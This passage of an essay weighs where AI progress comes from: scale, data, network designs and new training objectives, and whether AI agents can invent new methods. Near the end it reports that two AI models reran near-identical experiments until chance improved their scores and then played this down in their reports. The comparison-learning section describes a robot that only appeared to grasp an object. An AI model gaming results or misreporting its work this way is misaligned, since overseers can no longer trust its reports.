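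Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold efficiency gain came from. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to transformers from older LSTM networks, which read text one token at a time, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

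Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold and left a gap of about 290-fold.

Their explanation is that some methods help more at larger scale, as in the table of invented errors above. They trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching a loose loss target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a stricter one. They got this breakdown by extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets.

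| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The second row refers to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to an earlier rule that developers should put most of their extra compute into larger networks. The new rule is to grow the network and the training data equally. Together with the transformer, it accounts for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

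The transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. The curves were fitted to runs from $10^{16}$ operations upwards and then extended to the 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, about a million times more than the smallest runs, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also admit that few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Even with everything included, 3,360 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

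None of the changes in the table changed the objective, since both the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it predicted the next token. A gain of several thousand therefore came without reframing. Scaling alone doesn't explain it either, because training LSTMs with the same compute would have produced a much smaller gain. Similarly, the 2020 change of loss weighting in diffusion models greatly improved the pictures without changing the goal or the size of the network.

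The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. As budgets rise, the efficiency of modern mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with those of a few months earlier. If so, rising compute inflates their figures only slightly.

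Data may matter more than either the network or the objective. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7. They think this understates the work on models, much of which made very large training runs possible. Their test also used small models, which may benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones do.

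Other measurements don't fully agree with the picture of slow progress at small scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training time also falls when software makes better use of the chips, so a shorter training time doesn't necessarily mean fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using test scores instead of loss. Their estimates of progress in methods were somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent.

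### A sudden fall in the loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures relevant to this question. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This nearly restates the bitter lesson, and Pachocki is the chief scientist of a company that has bet on it.

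The measure is log-perplexity, defined in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) as the average next-token loss, here on text the model has not seen. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40%, and 47% on the correct token.

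*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would instead suggest that progress slows when compute grows steadily. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformers and cite an estimate that compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks by about 12% a year. If it starts at 0.50, it falls by 0.061 in the first year, 0.054 in the second and 0.047 in the third. A sevenfold acceleration therefore needs either a jump in compute or a better method.

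Scaling and better methods probably both contributed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The acceleration would then be two years of ordinary research arriving at once, followed by a few quick increases in scale to catch up. This is plausible, and it can't be ruled out from OpenAI's chart, which shows release dates but not the compute behind each model. Raschka wants to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help considerably to separate the effects of scale and method.

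The measurement has weaknesses too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a worry that the figures don't correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The test set is also OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code would do better on it without necessarily being better at anything else. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

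Some gains from better methods are large. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer operations. The company then used ten times more compute and beat every open base model on perplexity. Here too, the better method came first and scaling increased the gains, while the models were still learning to predict text.

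The same data contain one point in favour of changing the objective. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. On this reading, nearly all the improvement came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. The later training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of likely next tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, though it requires much more computation for each answer.

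## Does reframing drive progress outside image generation?

Language models don't fit well with the claim that reframing drives progress, because they improved faster than almost anything else in AI while their main training objective stayed the same. Other fields changed their objectives, and their gains varied widely.

### Predicting the next word

The goal "understand language" is as hard to score as "produce good images". Next-word prediction replaces it with a task that can be scored on any text, because the text contains the right answers. Predicting well requires knowledge; for example, a model has to add to correctly finish the sentence "Seventeen chairs and twenty-five more make".

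Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tested people on a version of this task in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951). Readers guessed an unfamiliar text one character at a time, and one reader got 89 of 129 characters right on the first try. Shannon estimated from such experiments that English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character once the reader has seen the previous hundred, compared with 4.75 bits for random strings of letters and spaces.

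The same idea makes a predictor a compressor, which is how Pachocki describes modern pretraining. Data takes fewer bits to store when a model can predict what comes next.

The objective was computable from the start. Its optimum is roughly right, although a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge. But for decades, the models that researchers could train learned little beyond common phrases and some grammar. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much size mattered by training eight versions of GPT-3, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, on the same text with the same loss. The largest answered two-digit addition problems almost perfectly. The next largest, with 13 billion weights, got about half of them right, and the smaller ones did poorly.

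In 2018 and 2019, researchers began to treat translation, summaries and question answering as passages for a model to continue. Next-word models had until then mostly been components of speech recognisers and translation systems, so a defender of reframing can argue that this was the important change. It was a real change of view, but its success also depended on scale. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, translated English into French slightly worse than a program that swaps each word for its dictionary entry. Later models used the same loss, and improvements to networks and data made training thousands of times more efficient without changing it. The objective was necessary, but it had been available for decades before it produced good results.

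### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so somebody has to write a formula for the reward. That is easy for a game with a score and hard for a backflip, which anyone can recognise but few can define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a network trained on people's choices. Three processes run at the same time:

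1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise the reward that the network predicts.
2. The computer picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better.
3. The reward network trains on all the choices so far.

The network gives each moment a reward. The same formula used in an image reward model then predicts the person's choice between two clips from their total rewards. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of either answer from falling below 5%, so one careless click can't distort the rewards much.

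| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, standard tasks | 700 | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Substantial learning on most; stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 | Success for much of each run |

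The backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward formula that its researchers spent two hours writing. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on height and a few other quantities. The robot trained with it also flipped, but less elegantly.

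One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the framing. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network to predict the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, although a comparison contains less information than the total reward. They think this is because rewards vary so much in size, which makes the regression harder. On the Atari games, neither version was consistently better.

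The learned reward also had flaws. One robot meant to grasp an object put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. In another test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A Pong agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies, because the reward network had learned only part of the game from the early clips. The objective therefore meets the condition of a right optimum only as far as people can see what is happening, and only if they keep judging the agent's new behaviour.

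Before 2017, other researchers had already used comparisons to learn rewards on small problems with hand-coded features. The formula dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues describe their main contribution as scaling the approach up to deep networks.

It helped most after scaling had produced large language models. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original with 175 billion, so for this purpose the new training improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. This is the strongest single result in favour of reframing outside image generation. But the small model had also learned from answers that people wrote, and both models had already learned to predict the next token. The test also measured people's approval, which the training had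 optimised.

### Denoising robot movements and proteins

A robot can learn by copying people, most simply by minimising the squared error between its movements and theirs. This brings back the one-pixel problem. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the robot learns the average and drives into the obstacle. An earlier remedy, from 2021, used a network that scores every possible movement, but training it required estimating a normalising constant and was often unstable.

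In 2023, Cheng Chi and colleagues applied the denoising objective to robot control. Their method, Diffusion Policy, adds noise to a short sequence of demonstrated movements and trains a network to remove it, given the robot's camera images. Across 12 tasks, it improved on the best earlier methods by 46.9% on average. In a test where a real robot pushed a T-shaped block into place, Diffusion Policy succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% for the best competing method.

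Avoiding averaging may not be the reason for Diffusion Policy's gain, because the method also plans several movements at once. In the same year, Tony Zhao and colleagues used a variational autoencoder instead of diffusion and found that planning 100 movements at a time rather than one raised the success rate from 1% to 44%. In 2025 Chaoyi Pan and colleagues compared denoising policies with regression on common benchmarks and concluded that the ability to represent several different solutions didn't explain the advantage. They attributed it instead to computing the answer in stages, with a training target for each stage and some added noise. A regression network that did this in two steps performed essentially as well as flow matching.

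Denoising is still a standard choice for robots, though not the only one. In 2024, Physical Intelligence used flow matching for π0, a model that controls several kinds of robot. A few months later, its researchers trained a version that predicts compressed movements one token at a time, like a language model. It performed about as well and trained up to five times faster.

In protein structure prediction, the biggest advance came before the field adopted diffusion models. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicted the shapes of many single proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory experiments. Its loss mostly measured how far each predicted atom was from its true position. This objective makes sense when a sequence usually folds into one shape, because the model has few alternative shapes to average over.

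In 2024, AlphaFold 3 replaced the last part of AlphaFold 2 with a diffusion model. The network receives atoms at randomly disturbed positions and estimates the correct ones. AlphaFold 2 used special geometry for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and penalties for chemically impossible arrangements. The diffusion model needed neither during training, so it could also handle DNA and small drug molecules. Josh Abramson and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 3 placed about 76% of drug-like molecules correctly on a standard test, compared with 52% for a conventional docking program that received the protein's true structure. The improvement was small for single proteins, which AlphaFold 2 already predicted well.

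The AlphaFold 3 team also rebuilt much of the rest of the network and widened the training data, so not all of the gain came from the new objective. With diffusion, the model also began to invent ordered structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The team reduced this by adding predictions from an older version of AlphaFold to the training data. Open models that followed, including Chai-1 and Boltz-2, kept the diffusion stage. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested several of these systems and found that they did much worse on binding sites unlike those in their training data, which suggests that part of their success came from memorisation.

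### An elegant objective with little to show for it

Successful methods are easy to remember, so a fair sample should include a failure. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and two colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation. Classifiers often learn shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. A computer can't score a goal like "ignore coincidences", so the method uses training data from several settings to search for features on which the same classifier is best in every setting.

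They demonstrated it on coloured handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low and high. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network that looked only at shape could be right 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test set. A network that looked only at colour would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The new objective favours shape because shape predicts the label equally well in both training sets, and colour doesn't. Ordinary training scored 17% on the test, and the new objective scored 67%.

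In 2020, two of the four inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared it with ordinary training and other specialised methods on seven data sets, tuning every method equally. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Even on the coloured digits, their method and ordinary training each got only about half the answers right when the researchers chose settings without looking at the test set.

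The exact objective nests one optimisation inside another, so the inventors had trained on an easier approximation. The approximation's optimum was correct only under assumptions that real data may not meet. A reframing can thus have a good theory and solve the problem it was demonstrated on, yet add nothing in practice. Score matching was more successful, but it took 14 years, from 2005 to 2019, to produce competitive images.

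### Is it the data instead?

Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed a different explanation in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay for the website Edge. The essay lists six famous advances, with the ages of the main algorithm and the main data set at the time of each.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of data set (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
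| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the data sets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms for many breakthroughs already exist and that the right data would make those breakthroughs possible.

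The comparison is suggestive, but it dates algorithms and data inconsistently. It dates the algorithms from their first publication, although five of the six systems used a later variant, but it dates Watson's documents from their latest update. Six examples picked by one person also can't show how many old algorithms still fail when given new data. The computers were new too, so a column for hardware would look much like the column for data.

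Jack Morris made a similar case in a 2025 essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI*. He links four breakthroughs in AI to four sources of data. Deep networks learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, transformers from internet text, chatbots from human ratings, and reasoning models from programs that can check an answer. Morris adds that researchers who spent about a year building a rival to the transformer got roughly the same performance from the same data. He infers that each data set limits what any method can learn from it.

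The essay dates learning from human ratings to 2022, five years after the backflip experiment. The earlier date helps Morris in one way, since it makes the idea even older than the essay says. But the experiment also shows a problem with separating ideas from data, because the training objective can determine what counts as data. The human comparisons didn't exist until researchers collected them for their objective. Similarly, web text became useful for training at such a large scale because next-word prediction requires no labels.

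Image generation offers a test of whether data sets limit progress, because some of its advances came on fixed data. ImageNet's photographs and the small CIFAR-10 pictures both date from about 2009. On CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues greatly improved their pictures by changing only the loss weighting. On ImageNet, new objectives and training recipes kept improving one-step generators of a fixed size during 2026. If a data set sets a ceiling, image generators were far below it for most of this period.

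Text-to-image models are a better case for Morris. A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels can't learn to follow a sentence, whatever its objective. Captioned images from the web became available in bulk at almost the same time as good diffusion models. Ho and colleagues published their diffusion model in June 2020, and in January 2021 OpenAI announced the first DALL-E, trained on 250 million captioned images. LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion image links with captions, followed in March 2022. Stable Diffusion, trained on parts of it, came out that August. By Wissner-Gross's method, Stable Diffusion's algorithm was then seven years old and its data was less than a year old.

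Two comparisons help separate these causes. DALL-E predicted image codes one at a time. In December 2021, OpenAI trained a diffusion model called GLIDE on the same captioned images, with roughly the same compute and 3.5 billion weights to DALL-E's 12 billion. People judged GLIDE's pictures more realistic than DALL-E's 87% of the time and closer to the caption 69% of the time. GLIDE also used guidance, which may explain part of the difference, but the training data can't explain it.

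In 2022, Google built large models of both types. Its diffusion model Imagen and its code-predicting model Parti had almost identical FIDs on captioned photographs, 7.27 and 7.23, though Parti had 20 billion weights and Imagen's image networks had about 3 billion. With enough captioned images, either objective could produce good pictures, and diffusion did so with a smaller network. So captioned data probably determined when people could first type a sentence and get a picture, and the objective affected picture quality and network size.

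### Can AI systems invent new methods?

If good reframings were easy to find, AI agents that write and run their own experiments should be finding them. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) gives such agents 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. Each agent receives the code of several strong human methods and may change only one component, such as the training objective or part of the network. It can't enlarge the model or alter the test. On each measure, a score of 0 matches the worst human method and 50 matches the best.

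Averaged over measures and tasks, the best human methods scored 42.6 and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 36.0. In image generation and other vision tasks, the best agent scored 34.4 and the human methods 41.3. But in four areas, including optimisation and robotics, at least one agent scored higher than the human methods.

Lyu and colleagues also compared telling agents to invent a method with telling them to tune an existing one. Tuning was easier for the weaker models, while the two strongest did about equally well on both. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown, and that new mechanisms were rare and seldom came with a reason to expect them to work. When agents were given a compute budget to divide among small and large trial runs, as a researcher would, four of the five did worse than before.

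*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way of training language models after pretraining. Their results were compared with those of a human method from early 2026, unknown to both, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently with ideas from earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then played down the reruns in their reports.

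Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short of it. So for these models, getting an idea to work was a problem, not just coming up with one. Owen and Bye tested only one method, and they note that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier.

Other tests gave similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that spent up to six days on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and the papers' human authors rejected both results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to speed up training, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. Clune's *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that a fully AI-written paper passed the first round of review at a workshop,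 but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

Agents do better at applying a known idea in a new setting. Fable 5 started training on shrunken images, which sped up the fastest known recipe for training a CIFAR-10 classifier by 7.6%. The technique was common in ImageNet training, but nobody had published it for CIFAR-10 speed records. This resembles how diffusion reached robotics, though on a much smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, says that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still decide which ideas to pursue.

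These failures are only weak evidence that good reframings are scarce, since most of the tests rewarded improvement on an existing measure within days, and a reframing can look unpromising for years. The history of human research suggests that ideas are less scarce than the ability to tell which ones will work. Next-word prediction, learning from comparisons and score matching were all published long before they proved useful, and so were objectives that never did. An agent that could run the right small experiments on old ideas might find useful objectives without inventing any, but four of the five agents got worse on the part of MLS-Bench that involved choosing such experiments.
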